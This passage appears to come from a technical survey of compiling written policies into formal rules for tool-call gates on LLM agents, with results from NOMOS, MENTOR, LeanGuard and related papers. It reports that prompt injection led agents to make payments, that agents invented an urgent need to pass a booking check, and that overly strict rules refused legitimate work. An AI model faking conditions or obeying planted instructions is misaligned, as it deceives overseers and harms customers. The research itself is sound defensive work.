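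The earlier argument for refusing doubtful actions depended on needless refusals doing far less damage than harmful actions. On that runway, the damage was of the same order in both cases. If the damage is equal, refusing is better only when more than half of the doubtful actions are harmful.

#### Loosening a rule that gets in the way

When a strict rule obstructs people, they may also replace it with a permissive one. Yu and colleagues did this with their own banking policy. Its first version required a separate confirmation before any change, but the simulated customers give one instruction and never reply, so the rule blocked legitimate work. The replacement requires only that the customer asked for the change.

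The replacement rule treats any payment to a known payee as a requested one. With gemma-4 as the agent, planted instructions led to such payments in 8 of 288 runs. The old rule would presumably have refused those payments, along with the legitimate ones.

Yu and colleagues revised the policy using only runs without attacks, to avoid tailoring it to the test. An operator who adjusts a gate in response to complaints is in a similar position, because ordinary work reveals the problems that refusals cause but not the harm they prevent. There seems to be little published evidence that operators switch tool-call gates off altogether, but the banking case shows how a reasonable adjustment can leave a gap in protection.

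### Why agents repeat refused calls

After a refusal, the agent has the same task, tools and information as before, plus an error message. If the message doesn't point to an alternative, the agent is often most likely to repeat the action it just tried. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that this kind of stalling was the most common failure of the other shields they tested.

One of those shields was DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call against the written policy. In one test, the agent, a small open model called Gemma 4, had to book a flight using details from an earlier reservation. DynaGuard refused 50 lookup calls in a row because it judged that the agent needed the user's confirmation, which lookups don't require. DynaGuard has no compiled formula, but it misread the same sentence in the airline policy, and the NOMOS confirmation rule contains the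 same misreading.

The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached its limit, even after the test software prompted it to finish. DynaGuard's judge receives only the calls that went through, so it had no record of its earlier refusals and kept giving the same explanation.

Even a correct refusal can leave an agent stuck. In another test, a user asked for business class on a 90-minute flight. The company's travel manual allows only economy on short flights unless there is an urgent business need. A shield built with AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of the runs the agent booked nothing.

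#### Adding advice to the refusal

The MENTOR shield uses language models to translate a manual into LTL formulas and limits on each tool's inputs. A program then works out which tool calls are unsafe and which make progress at each stage of a task. When the shield blocks a call, it quotes the relevant sentence of the manual and proposes a specific call that the rules permit, such as the same booking in economy.

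Proposing an alternative also helps because an error message that names only the missing condition can prompt an agent to fake it. When the booking tool itself rejected business class with a message that an urgent need was required, unshielded agents often invented one.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec rules produced by the same translation process. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. MENTOR did better in 14 of 16 combinations of agent and task area. Qwen3, another small open model, succeeded on 28% of office tasks, such as installing software, with no shield, 19% with the AgentSpec rules and 58% with MENTOR. The two shields also differ in other ways, so advice may not explain the whole gap.

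Sometimes an explanation is enough. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, wrote checks by hand for three benchmarks and had each refusal explain which requirement the call had violated. They tested two older OpenAI models:

| Benchmark | Model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
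| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline gains could be due to chance, but none of the results suggests that the checks hindered the agents. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped the agents find a permitted way to finish. Blocking forbidden actions evidently need not hinder an agent much when the rules are right and the agent can understand a refusal.

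Weak models may not follow MENTOR's suggestions, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes repeated blocked calls despite them. A second version of the shield therefore acts while the model is writing. It gives zero probability to text that could lead only to a forbidden tool and raises the probability of text that leads to a useful one. This raised Llama's success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. However, this version works only if the builder has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities.

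Advice can't make up for a wrong rule, because the shield derives its suggestions from φ. Under the faulty authentication rule, it would have no permitted call to suggest. MENTOR also stops an agent from ending a task while it has a duty left under the manual, so a duty that the translator invented could prevent the agent from ever finishing. In one set of tests, Anand and colleagues limited this risk by letting the agent finish after 25 calls, even if duties remained.

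### How strict errors show in service

Stalling shows up in the log as more calls per task and fewer completed tasks. On the office tasks, DynaGuard raised Qwen3's average from 4.3 calls per task to 13.3, while the share of successful attempts fell from 62% to 34%.

The number of refusals alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is too strict, because a correct rule also refuses many calls when the agent keeps breaking the policy. Finding out requires comparing the refused calls with what the policy permits. Yu and colleagues did this for 109 calls that their airline and retail rules would have refused. All of these calls came from runs that an agent without the gate had completed successfully. They gave the policy and each conversation to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and asked it to judge whether the policy permitted the call.

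The model classified 57 of the calls as permitted by the policy. In 48 of these, the dispute was over whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes announced together. The rules are too strict in those cases only if the policy's author meant one "yes" to cover them all. In the other nine cases, the gate was right six times, according to the records. The remaining three were false refusals under the basic economy rule, all in a single task. The model had also wrongly agreed with that rule in a fourth case.

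Overall results would not have revealed the fault. With the gate in place, the agent's success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, because the other rules prevented mistakes that would have ruined tasks. An overly strict rule may affect only a few customers, such as those who want to upgrade from basic economy, but it blocks every attempt they make. The operator may never hear about it if the agent blames "a system restriction" and the customer gives up.

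The log should therefore record what the agent did after each refusal. If it changed its plan and finished the task, the refusal was probably useful. If it repeated the call, gave up or handed the customer to a human, a reviewer should compare the call with the policy sentence behind the rule and with the rest of the policy. A reviewer who read only the sentence about basic economy would have approved the rule, because the permission to change cabins is in a different clause.

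## Checking the compiled rules before they are switched on

A builder with a set of sentences and the rules compiled from them needs to know whether the two agree. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives this goal a precise form under the name mutual entailment. The text and the formal policy must lead to the same decision in every state that the deployed system can reach. If R is the set of traces the system can produce, the condition is

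*L(φ) ∩ R = ψ ∩ R*

The equation rules out permissive and strict errors alike, but only on traces that this system can produce.

If the original constraint and the compiled rule were both formulas, a computer could compare them. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converts two LTL formulas into automata and checks whether the second accepts every trace that the first accepts. If it doesn't, the program returns a trace that only the first accepts. The paper uses this check to ensure that translated driving instructions comply with a fixed list of safety formulas. The check runs in only one direction, so an instruction formula that forbids everything would pass. It also assumes the safety formulas are correct, so it can't expose a mistake in them.

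But ψ exists only in the author's intentions and, imperfectly, in the sentence, not as a formula. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that natural language is so ambiguous that any automatic check of whether a formula matches a sentence can give only a probable answer. Even that requires someone to define the terms first, such as which data count as sensitive. A builder therefore has to rely on partial checks, which range from reading the formula to attacking the finished system.

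### Reading the rule and translating it back

The simplest check is to have someone who hasn't seen the original sentence put φ into plain English, then have whoever wrote the sentence compare the two. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) adds two criteria. Every requirement in the text must have at least one rule (coverage), and every rule must have a basis in the text (faithfulness).

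FORGE, a tool-call gate, uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. One rule blocks an action if it sends something to an outsider, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. In Datalog, these conditions are ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a), so a reviewer can match them to the sentence one by one.

The definition of "tainted" is separate from the rule and has two lines. The first marks untrusted input as tainted, and the second passes the mark on to every event that depends on a tainted one. If a translator left out the second line, the rule would look the same but never fire, because an email that the agent writes is not itself an untrusted input. The reviewer therefore has to read the definitions as well as the rule.

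Coverage is easy to check if the compiler stores the source sentence with each rule, as NOMOS and MENTOR do. Yu and colleagues report that NOMOS drew candidate rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing that a gate could enforce, but a person should confirm that.

A compiled rule can also cover only part of its clause. The retail policy requires confirmation before any action that updates the database, but the compiled rule guards six tools and omits the one that changes a customer's address. Reviewers therefore need to check coverage tool by tool.

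Expert corrections made the Safety Chip robot safer and more successful, which showed that review helps. But researchers surveyed by Greenman and colleagues misread about one formula in seven. Translating rules back into English is weakest as a check when the English wording caused the error, as with the two senses of "until". The arrival rule at the crossing translates back as "never step onto the crossing at red", which many people would accept as a paraphrase of the original. Reversed rules and wrong propositions are much easier to notice.

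### Comparing independent translations

If two people or two different models translate the same sentence, a program can run the inclusion check in both directions. When it finds a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids, it shows the trace to the sentence's author, who doesn't need to know any LTL to decide whether the trace should be allowed.

Suppose one translator writes the correct crossing rule, and the other writes the arrival rule. The program might return this trace:

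1. The robot is at A, and the light is off.
2. The robot is on the crossing, and the light is amber.
3. The robot is still on the crossing, and the light is red.

The arrival rule allows the robot to be on the crossing during a red light if it stepped out before the light changed. An author who wrote "Do not be on the crossing while the light is red" will see at once that this should be forbidden.

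Comparing the two translations does not reveal mistakes that both translators make. If one translator errs on 17% of sentences, as the best model did in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, and the other makes the same mistake in half of those cases, 8.5% of the rules would be wrong without any disagreement between the translators.

Asking one model several times keeps s high. The majority vote in NOMOS removes unstable answers but keeps mistakes that the model repeats. The authentication rule that blocked its own lookup tools appeared four times among the retail candidates, and it passed the vote when Yu and colleagues switched off the check that repairs it.

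Different models help more, but they can also have trouble with the same clause. Gemma-4 attached the airline's insurance condition to the tool for changing flights, and a larger commercial model attached it to the tool for changing baggage. Neither tool has the input that the condition reads. A comparison would have exposed the disagreement, but both versions were wrong, so the author must be able to reject both.

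A builder can also generate test traces from a single formula by introducing common mistakes on purpose. A program could swap U and W, reverse a condition, or replace "enter" with "be", then find a trace on which the altered formula differs from φ. The rule's author says whether the rule should allow that trace, which shows which version is right. This method doesn't need a second translator, but it only tests for mistakes on the builder's list.

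Long rules produce many disagreements between translations, as Saha and colleagues found with Virginia's driving code. An author comparing these translations would have many traces to judge, and should start with the rules that protect against the worst hazards.

### Structural checks

A rule that can never work is wrong whatever its sentence meant, and a program can often detect this without understanding the sentence. NOMOS needs the candidate rule, a list of the tools with their inputs, and two small tables. One table lists the tools that can clear each condition, as a customer lookup clears "the user has not been authenticated". The other lists the inputs that each condition reads. The program then works through these steps:

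1. Reject the rule if its condition isn't in the fixed vocabulary.
2. Look up the rule's type, which is either a prohibition or a precondition.
3. Reject the rule if only certain tools can clear its condition and this system has none of them.
4. Remove any tool that doesn't exist. If the rule covers "all tools", keep it only if its condition is a general one, such as authentication.
5. If the rule requires confirmation, remove the tools that only read data.
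6. If the condition reads an input, remove the tools that don't take that input.
7. Remove the tools that clear the rule's own condition.
8. Reject the rule if no tools remain.

The retail authentication rule initially covers every tool. It passes the first six steps, and step 7 removes the two lookup tools from it, which leaves a rule that guards ten tools and can be satisfied. Step 3 rejects the same kind of rule in the airline system, which has no authentication tools. A further check compares the surviving rules and flags any that require contradictory states for the same tool.

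Yu and colleagues measured what these checks contribute by collecting one set of candidate rules for each policy, 69 for the airline and 46 for the retailer, and processing each set repeatedly with different checks switched off. They counted a rule as inoperable if only its own tools could clear it, if no tool could clear it, or if it read an input that its tool doesn't take.

| Check switched off | Airline rules | Inoperable | Retail rules | Inoperable |
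|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rule blocks its own remedy | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Confirmation only for changes | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool takes the input | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Some tool can clear the condition | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Limits on "all tools" | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Contradictory states | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All of them | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

With no checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules were inoperable. The zeros in the first row are less impressive because the three tests for inoperability closely match three of the checks. Switching off the checks one at a time produced four inoperable airline rules in total, compared with eight when all the checks were off. The checks probably overlap, so a rule that gets past one often fails another.

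The table omits some defects. Without the confirmation check, the airline's confirmation rule could work but again covered tools that only look things up. Without the limit on "all tools", a rule about compensation applied to the booking tool, which its source clause doesn't mention.

The checks take milliseconds, so the NOMOS gate repeats most of them whenever it loads a set of rules. These load-time checks caught the commercial model's faulty authentication rule for the airline. But the check for self-blocking looks at one rule at a time, so the gate accepted two rules that Yu and colleagues had written to deadlock each other.

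A short loop would find such deadlocks. It starts with the tools that the agent can call immediately, adds every tool whose conditions those tools can satisfy, and repeats with the larger set until nothing changes. Any tool that the loop never adds is permanently blocked.

The equivalent checks for an LTL shield are whether any trace satisfies φ, whether the rule's trigger can occur in the model, and whether a shield exists. Adding the task, as in the crossing example, also exposes rules that the agent can obey only by doing nothing. A rule can pass all the structural checks and still have the wrong meaning, as the basic economy rule did.

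### Analyzers for empty and conflicting rules

Some rule languages come with an analyzer that can check rules against all possible requests at once. One is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon whose rules permit or forbid actions. Its tools can find rules that conflict and rules that are vacuous, for example because their conditions could never be true. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use Cedar to check policies that a language model writes from English instructions.

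In one system, Gemini 3 Pro writes a candidate policy. Cedar's tools check the syntax, compare the policy with a list of the available tools and their inputs, and check for vacuous and conflicting rules. If they find a problem, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three times. Two more model calls then judge whether the policy matches the instructions.

The analyzer catches contradictions, such as a rule that applies only when a ticket is both economy and business class. But it can't detect a condition that is logically possible but never true in practice, such as one that requires the "customer record" tag that nobody applies.

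Conflicts between rules are useful clues to mistranslation because policy authors often write both a ban and an exception. If a compiler turned the airline's ban on modifying basic economy flights and its permission to change cabins into separate rules for the same tool, an analyzer could report the conflict. The analyzer would miss the problem if the compiler never turned the permission into a rule, as in NOMOS, where rules can only block.

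Palumbo and colleagues describe similar checks for Datalog, including a search for redundant rules. A redundant rule may be harmless, but it may also be a correct, narrow rule made redundant by a mistaken, broader one. Their analysis can also list the conditions under which the rules would block a sensitive action, so the author can compare them with the original sentence.

A company that buys a product for turning English into Cedar should ask which of these checks the product runs. Checks for syntax, conflicts and vacuous rules show that a policy is coherent, but a coherent policy can still be a mistranslation. The company should also ask how the product compares the policy with the original English, and who judges whether they match.

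### Labeled example traces

Examples test meaning more directly. Someone writes short traces, labels each one "allowed" or "forbidden" according to the sentence, and runs φ on them. φ is too permissive if it allows a forbidden trace, and too strict if it forbids an allowed one.

Good examples probe the details that a translator is likely to lose. Anand and colleagues use a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking, and forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. Two traces would test whether the rules keep track of the route:

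| Trace | Correct label | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Check Toronto–Chicago, then book Toronto–Montreal | Forbidden | One distance check unlocks every route (permissive) |
| Find that one route is under 500 km, then book a flight on a longer route after checking its distance | Allowed | One short route bans all flights (strict) |

MENTOR automates the process with three model roles. The translator writes the formulas, and the evaluator writes traces from the manual and labels them. A program runs the formulas on the traces and reports disagreements to the translator, which can revise a formula or contest a label by citing the manual. The evaluator reviews contested labels, and an orchestrator referees if the dispute continues. The loop stops when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

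Anand and colleagues say that agreement provides only "some evidence" that the formulas match the manual. Their own ablation supports this caution. They changed the model that ran the loop, gave the resulting shields to the same agents, and measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in three runs out of three. These are the results for three of the models:

| Agent | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet | GPT-5.5 |
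|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Office | 38% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | Office | 64% | 34% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 | Office | 75% | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 | Retail | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| Qwen3 | Retail | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 | Retail | 33% | 32% | 35% |

With Llama 3.1 on office tasks, changing only the writer of the specification moved the success rate from 9% to 47%. GPT-5.5 wrote the best office specification for all three agents, but its retail specification was the worst of the three for Llama 3.1. The standard errors are between four and seven points, so the small differences mean little, but those two gaps are too large to dismiss. A builder therefore can't assume that the best translator in one domain will be the best in another.

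These three-run scores are not comparable with the results for unshielded agents, which come from a harder measure that requires success in all five runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, the chance that three of those runs picked at random all succeeded is 4 in 10, but the five-run score is zero. Shielded agents can therefore score higher even if the shield does nothing.

A shield built from another model's specification, which is not in the table, may have been no better than having none. With it, Gemma 4's three-run score on the office tasks was 55%. Without a shield, Gemma 4 completed just over half of the tasks in five runs out of five, and its three-run score can't be lower than that.

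#### When one model writes both the formula and the tests

In MENTOR's main experiments, Claude Opus 5 ran the whole loop, so its tests could miss its own translation errors. Suppose a model reads "be on the crossing" as "step onto the crossing". As translator, it writes the arrival rule. As evaluator, it writes a forbidden trace in which the robot steps out at red and an allowed trace in which the robot steps out with the light off. The formula gives the expected answer on both. Even if the model includes a trace in which the robot is still on the crossing after the light turns red, it will label that trace "allowed". More tests of the same kind will not help, because every label comes from the same misreading.

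People can also repeat a mistake when they write rules by hand to check the compiled ones. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with a set they had written by hand, and all 228 refusals they examined were correct under the handwritten rules. The measured precision was therefore perfect, but the comparison could not reveal an error about basic economy that both sets contained.

Whoever wrote the sentence is the best person to label the traces, and should do so before seeing the formula. If that person has time to label only a few, they should label those on which two plausible readings of the sentence differ. A different model can suggest traces, but the writer should decide the labels.

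### Replay over recorded runs

If an agent has already been working without a shield, its records can reveal rules that are too strict. Yu and colleagues run their compiled rules over old conversations that ended in success. For each combination of rule and tool, they count the calls that the rule would have refused, and they flag the combination if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls.

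They found the reversed payment rule this way. They set the limit below 100% because that rule let two legitimate requests through. A limit of 100% might have flagged the rule on a small sample, then cleared it once the records included either request.

No airline or retail rule reached the limit. The rule requiring confirmation before a booking came closest and would have refused five of six calls. Many such refusals result from the strict reading that each "yes" covers only one change, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong. One combination had no calls in successful runs, and Yu and colleagues rightly report it as unobserved rather than as passed.

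The faulty basic economy rule also stayed below the limit. It would have refused 15 calls in successful runs, all attempts to change only the cabin. Anyone reading those calls would have seen the pattern, so a builder should look at the refused calls as well as the rates.

A small sample can miss rare errors. A rule that wrongly refuses 7% of legitimate calls still has about a 4% chance of refusing none in a sample of 44 legitimate calls. A successful run may also contain calls that should have been refused. Anand and colleagues found that the scoring in a hospital admissions benchmark ignores the inputs an agent gives its tools. In 68% of unshielded Qwen3's "successful" runs, the agent registered a patient with details that didn't match its own lookups. Replaying those runs would make a correct rule look far too strict.

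A high refusal rate can also be mistaken for success. Mondl and colleagues replayed their Cedar policies over runs of a medical records agent and counted each blocked run as a caught violation. The policies blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write data, but a single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all of them.

Two of the researchers' rules, one on restating the patient's identity and one on getting confirmation before a write, fired 416 times each. The agent may never have done either, but the counts would also be equal if both rules fired on every write regardless of what the agent had said. The researchers designed the experiment to measure how much of the written policy their rules covered, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

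Replaying successful runs can't expose a rule whose only error is being too permissive, because such a rule refuses nothing that it should allow. The builder needs records of harmful runs to find that error. Yu and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against gates with dead rules and replayed them after the repair described earlier. The repaired rules refused at least one of the attacker's calls in each of the 59 attacks (15 in Slack, 3 on the travel assistant and 41 on the office assistant).

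### Staged hazards

Most builders have no records of serious harm, so they have to stage hazards, preferably in a simulation. The shield passes if it stops each one, but the result is easy to misread when the agent decides whether to attempt the dangerous action.

Yu and colleagues ran 432 attacks against their banking gate. The agent tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 183 of them, and the gate blocked every attempt. The other 249 runs didn't test the gate because the agent never tried. A model that ignores malicious instructions could make a useless gate look perfect, and the weakness would appear only when someone replaced the model.

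Benchmarks can also overstate or understate how often attacks succeed. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of the Slack attacks as successful, although the gate had blocked every malicious call, because it scores those attacks by the calls the agent attempts. Palumbo and colleagues found the same problem when testing FORGE. When they discounted attacks whose calls the gate had blocked completely, one policy's attack success rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. In the banking tests, by contrast, some planted instructions led to payments to known payees, but the official score was zero because the money never reached the attacker.

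Sending the dangerous call straight to the shield is more reliable than going through the agent. A deterministic shield in the same state always gives the same answer to the same call, so testing ten different hazards is more useful than repeating one test ten times. The builder should cover every way of causing the harm that the original sentence describes, including through inaction.

In the crossing example, a test can easily miss a mistranslated formula. The obvious hazard to test is a robot at A trying to step out at red. The arrival rule's shield blocks this, and so does the red-only rule's shield, which lets the robot leave A only at amber. To expose both formulas, the builder also has to test stepping out at amber and staying on the crossing at amber.

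### The checks applied to the crossing

The table applies each check to the four wrong formulas from the crossing example. The two obvious traces show the robot crossing with the light off, labeled "allowed", and stepping onto the crossing at red, labeled "forbidden". In both boundary traces, the robot is on the crossing at amber. The trace where it leaves just before the light turns red is labeled "allowed", and the one where it is still there at red is labeled "forbidden".

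| Check | Arrival rule (permissive) | Off-only rule (strict) | Red-only rule (mixed) | Eventual-exit rule (permissive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation back into English | Easily missed | Probably caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| Comparison with a correct translation | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Does a shield exist? | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Does one exist if the robot must also reach B? | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
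| Does the shield block anything? | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two obvious traces | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Obvious and boundary traces | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Replay of safe crossings | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Staged hazard: step out at red | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| All three staged hazards | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |

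The results in the comparison row hold only if the other translator translated the rule correctly, and those in the trace rows hold only if the labels are correct. Replay and the full set of staged hazards need neither a second formula nor labels for whole traces, and together they catch all four errors. They are probably the best choice for a builder who can run only two checks on a running system.

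## Judging a report of compliance, and correcting the rule behind it

Counting violations of φ in the log can't show whether the agent is keeping to the intended rule. A working shield prevents every violation of φ, so the count is always zero, even if φ is a wrong translation of the rule.

If the robot crossed 200 times in a month under the red-only shield, every crossing would be at a red light, and the monthly report would list no violations.

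Such a count tests the software. In the retail experiments with NOMOS, Yu and colleagues found one call that the live gate had let through even though its rules block the same call on replay. But the count doesn't show whether φ matches the sentence.

To learn that, someone has to judge the record by another standard. One way is to write a second set of rules from the same policy and use it only for measuring. These reference rules expose behavior that they forbid but φ allows. They miss behavior that the author meant to forbid but both sets allow, and they wrongly count as violations behavior that the author meant to allow but they forbid. Another way is to have a person or a language model compare the record directly with the written policy.

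### A proved gate and a second opinion

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-call gate whose rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that the gate admits a call only if the rules, read as temporal logic, allow it. The gate treats missing information as an error and blocks the call. The rules cover the parts of τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies that a gate can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, a step that the proofs don't cover.

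Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid. With it, they executed none, though the researchers acknowledge that this result holds by construction.

They also used the Lean rules to compare LeanGuard with two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of conversations with no guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent, and 0.0% with LeanGuard. LeanGuard was bound to win because the test scored every guard on LeanGuard's own rules, so the result doesn't show which guard follows the written policy best.

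In a second, more informative measurement, a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the conversations and judged whether any executed call had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it. A version of the gate that also explains its refusals scored 6.5%, and the difference between the two versions could easily be chance. Judged by its own rules, the gate removed all of the violations, but by this measure it removed less than half.

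The true violation rate may not be 5.6% either. The flagged conversations contain 85 disputed calls, which the researchers sorted by subject:

| What the judge objected to | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, where LeanGuard had a confirmation on record | 33 |
| A decision based on facts that only the gate could see | 15 |
| A transfer to a human agent | 12 |
| Missing consent, where LeanGuard requires no confirmation | 11 |
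| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 9 |
| Something else | 3 |
| A call that only read data | 2 |

The judge was probably wrong about the 15 calls that depended on hidden facts. For example, it flagged international roaming even though the gate had a record that the customer was abroad. It was also wrong about the order of requests, which the policy doesn't regulate.

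The 33 disputes over recorded confirmations are harder to settle, because another language model acted as the confirmation screen in the experiment and it sometimes made mistakes too. An audit of the version with explanations found an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. The most likely real gaps are the 12 transfers and the 11 unconfirmed actions, because the Lean policy has no rule for them.

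The judge can miss violations as well as report false ones. It was also one of the five agents under test, so it graded some of its own conversations. The 5.6% is best treated as 75 conversations that somebody should check.

#### Refusals that the policy didn't ask for

Neither measurement exposes rules that are too strict. The researchers point out that two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the written policy. Of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped across its two versions, 164 broke no rules other than those two. A report that listed all 1,702 as "violations prevented" would be wrong about nearly one in ten.

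Most of those 164 calls broke a rule that limits how often an agent may modify a retail order. Task success in retail fell from 73.9% without the gate to 65.3% with it, but barely changed in the other two areas. The stricter rule may have contributed to that drop, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

In an extreme case, researchers testing LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, gave it permission to read data but not to change any. In the finance tasks, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 35.6% to zero, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate tasks from 86.7% to zero. The researchers warn against expecting the same protection from a usable gate.

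### What separate reference rules found

Yu and colleagues measured NOMOS with reference rules, 16 for the airline and eventually 11 for the retailer. They wrote these by hand and replayed them over the records of conversations with and without the gate. The rates below cover only calls that change the database:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
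| Changes executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations, if each change needs its own "yes" | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violations, if one "yes" covers a batch | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed without a violation, one "yes" per change | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Completed without a violation, one "yes" per batch | 35.6% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% |

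#### Two readings of one "yes"

Suppose the agent proposes to cancel one booking and make another, and the customer says "yes". The policy leaves some doubt about whether that answer covers both changes or only the first.

Without the gate, the airline's violation rate is 66.3% under the stricter reading and 36.8% under the looser one, although the behavior being measured is the same. The gate enforces the stricter reading, which Yu and colleagues think the wording supports, and their headline figures use it too.

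The gate helps for the airline under either reading, but for the retailer the conclusion depends on which reading is used. If each change needs its own "yes", the gate raises the retailer's share of tasks completed without a violation by 6.8 percentage points. The gain is only 0.7 points, which could be chance, if one "yes" covers a batch. Only the policy's author can say which result to report.

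A report should also give the number of changes alongside the violation rate, because a gate can lower the number of violations simply by keeping the agent from doing anything. In the airline tests, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate but completed more tasks, so inactivity doesn't explain that result. With Llama 3.3 as the airline agent, the guarded violation rate was 7.1%, which is higher than 2.6% but represents two violations among 28 changes in 250 conversations.

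#### Checking the measuring rules

Reference rules can be wrong too, so Yu and colleagues audited theirs. They sampled 160 database changes, half from each company, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each one. They gave the model the conversation and the policy clauses but not the reference rules' verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of the reference rules about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

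The reasons for the disagreements matter more than the total. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were plain errors by the model. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, most about whether one "yes" covers a batch, and one remained unresolved.

The last three, all in retail, were violations that the reference rules had missed. One agent had sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In two other conversations, an agent had exchanged an item for the same item. Yu and colleagues added a reference rule for each of the two clauses and counted again.

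With the gate, the retail violation rate rose from 3.3% to 6.9% in the recount, or from 19 violations to 40. All 21 additional violations fell under the two clauses, which the compiler had never turned into rules. The recount also added about 19 violations to the conversations without the gate, so the gate had made no difference to violations of these clauses. Its overall reduction in the violation rate shrank from eightfold to 4.5-fold.

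The original figure was low because the compiled rules and the reference rules left out the same clauses. Finding three missed calls in a sample of 80 was enough to show that more than half of the guarded violations had not been counted.

Thirteen of the other 19 violations came from the gap noted earlier in the confirmation rule, which leaves out the tool that changes a customer's address. Nine were calls to that tool, and four were later changes that relied on the same "yes". Five more occurred because the compiler had also missed a clause about looking up an order first. The last was the call that the live gate had wrongly let through.

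The cabin-upgrade error, which both sets of rules share, also made the gate look slightly more useful than it was. Without the gate, ten of the 234 airline violations were cabin changes that broke no other reference rule, and leaving them out lowers the violation rate from 66.3% to 63.5%.

### Scores that accept the wrong result

A count of "tasks completed" is only as reliable as the scoring behind it. In the hospital admissions test mentioned earlier, which comes from the SOP-Bench benchmark, Anand and colleagues found two flaws that together hide errors. The simulated registration tool returns the correct stored answer for the patient whatever the agent enters, and the scorer checks only that answer.

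An agent can therefore enter the wrong insurance status and still pass. Of the runs counted as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's were wrong in this way. The benchmark counted 29% of Qwen3's runs as successes, but the true figure must have been closer to 9%.

Those figures are for agents without a shield. With Anand and colleagues' MENTOR shield, none of the successful runs had this fault, because one of its rules compares the registration with the lookups. The official score doesn't reflect this improvement, so anyone who used that score to decide whether the shield was worth having would underestimate its benefit.

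### What a compliance report should contain

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask anyone who proposes a guardrail to say exactly what it assures, what drawbacks its restrictions might have, and who can challenge and repair it. They also ask for a clear separation between what has been proved, what has been measured, and what is merely expected. LeanGuard's proof covers obedience to the Lean rules, while the judge's 5.6% is a measurement against the written policy. Reporting both as "compliance" would mislead the reader.

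For a shield built from sentences, those questions lead to a fairly short list. The table fills it in for the retail confirmation rule in NOMOS:

| Item | Retail confirmation rule |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | Get the customer's confirmation before any action that updates the database |
| Compiled rule | Block six tools until the customer confirms; each "yes" covers one change |
| What the translation left out | The tool that changes a customer's address |
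| How often the rule fired | 84% of the gate's 208 refusals |
| Who wrote the measuring rules | The gate's own developers, by hand; a language model checked a sample of the verdicts |
| False refusals | 30 disputed refusals in a replay of successful runs, all over whether one "yes" covers several changes |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 47.8%, against 41.0% without the gate, or 47.1% if one "yes" covers a batch |

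The last row describes the whole gate, since a task can break any rule. The report should also list every clause that has no rule, such as the two on refunds and exchanges. Readers can't infer these omissions from the log, because a missing rule never fires.

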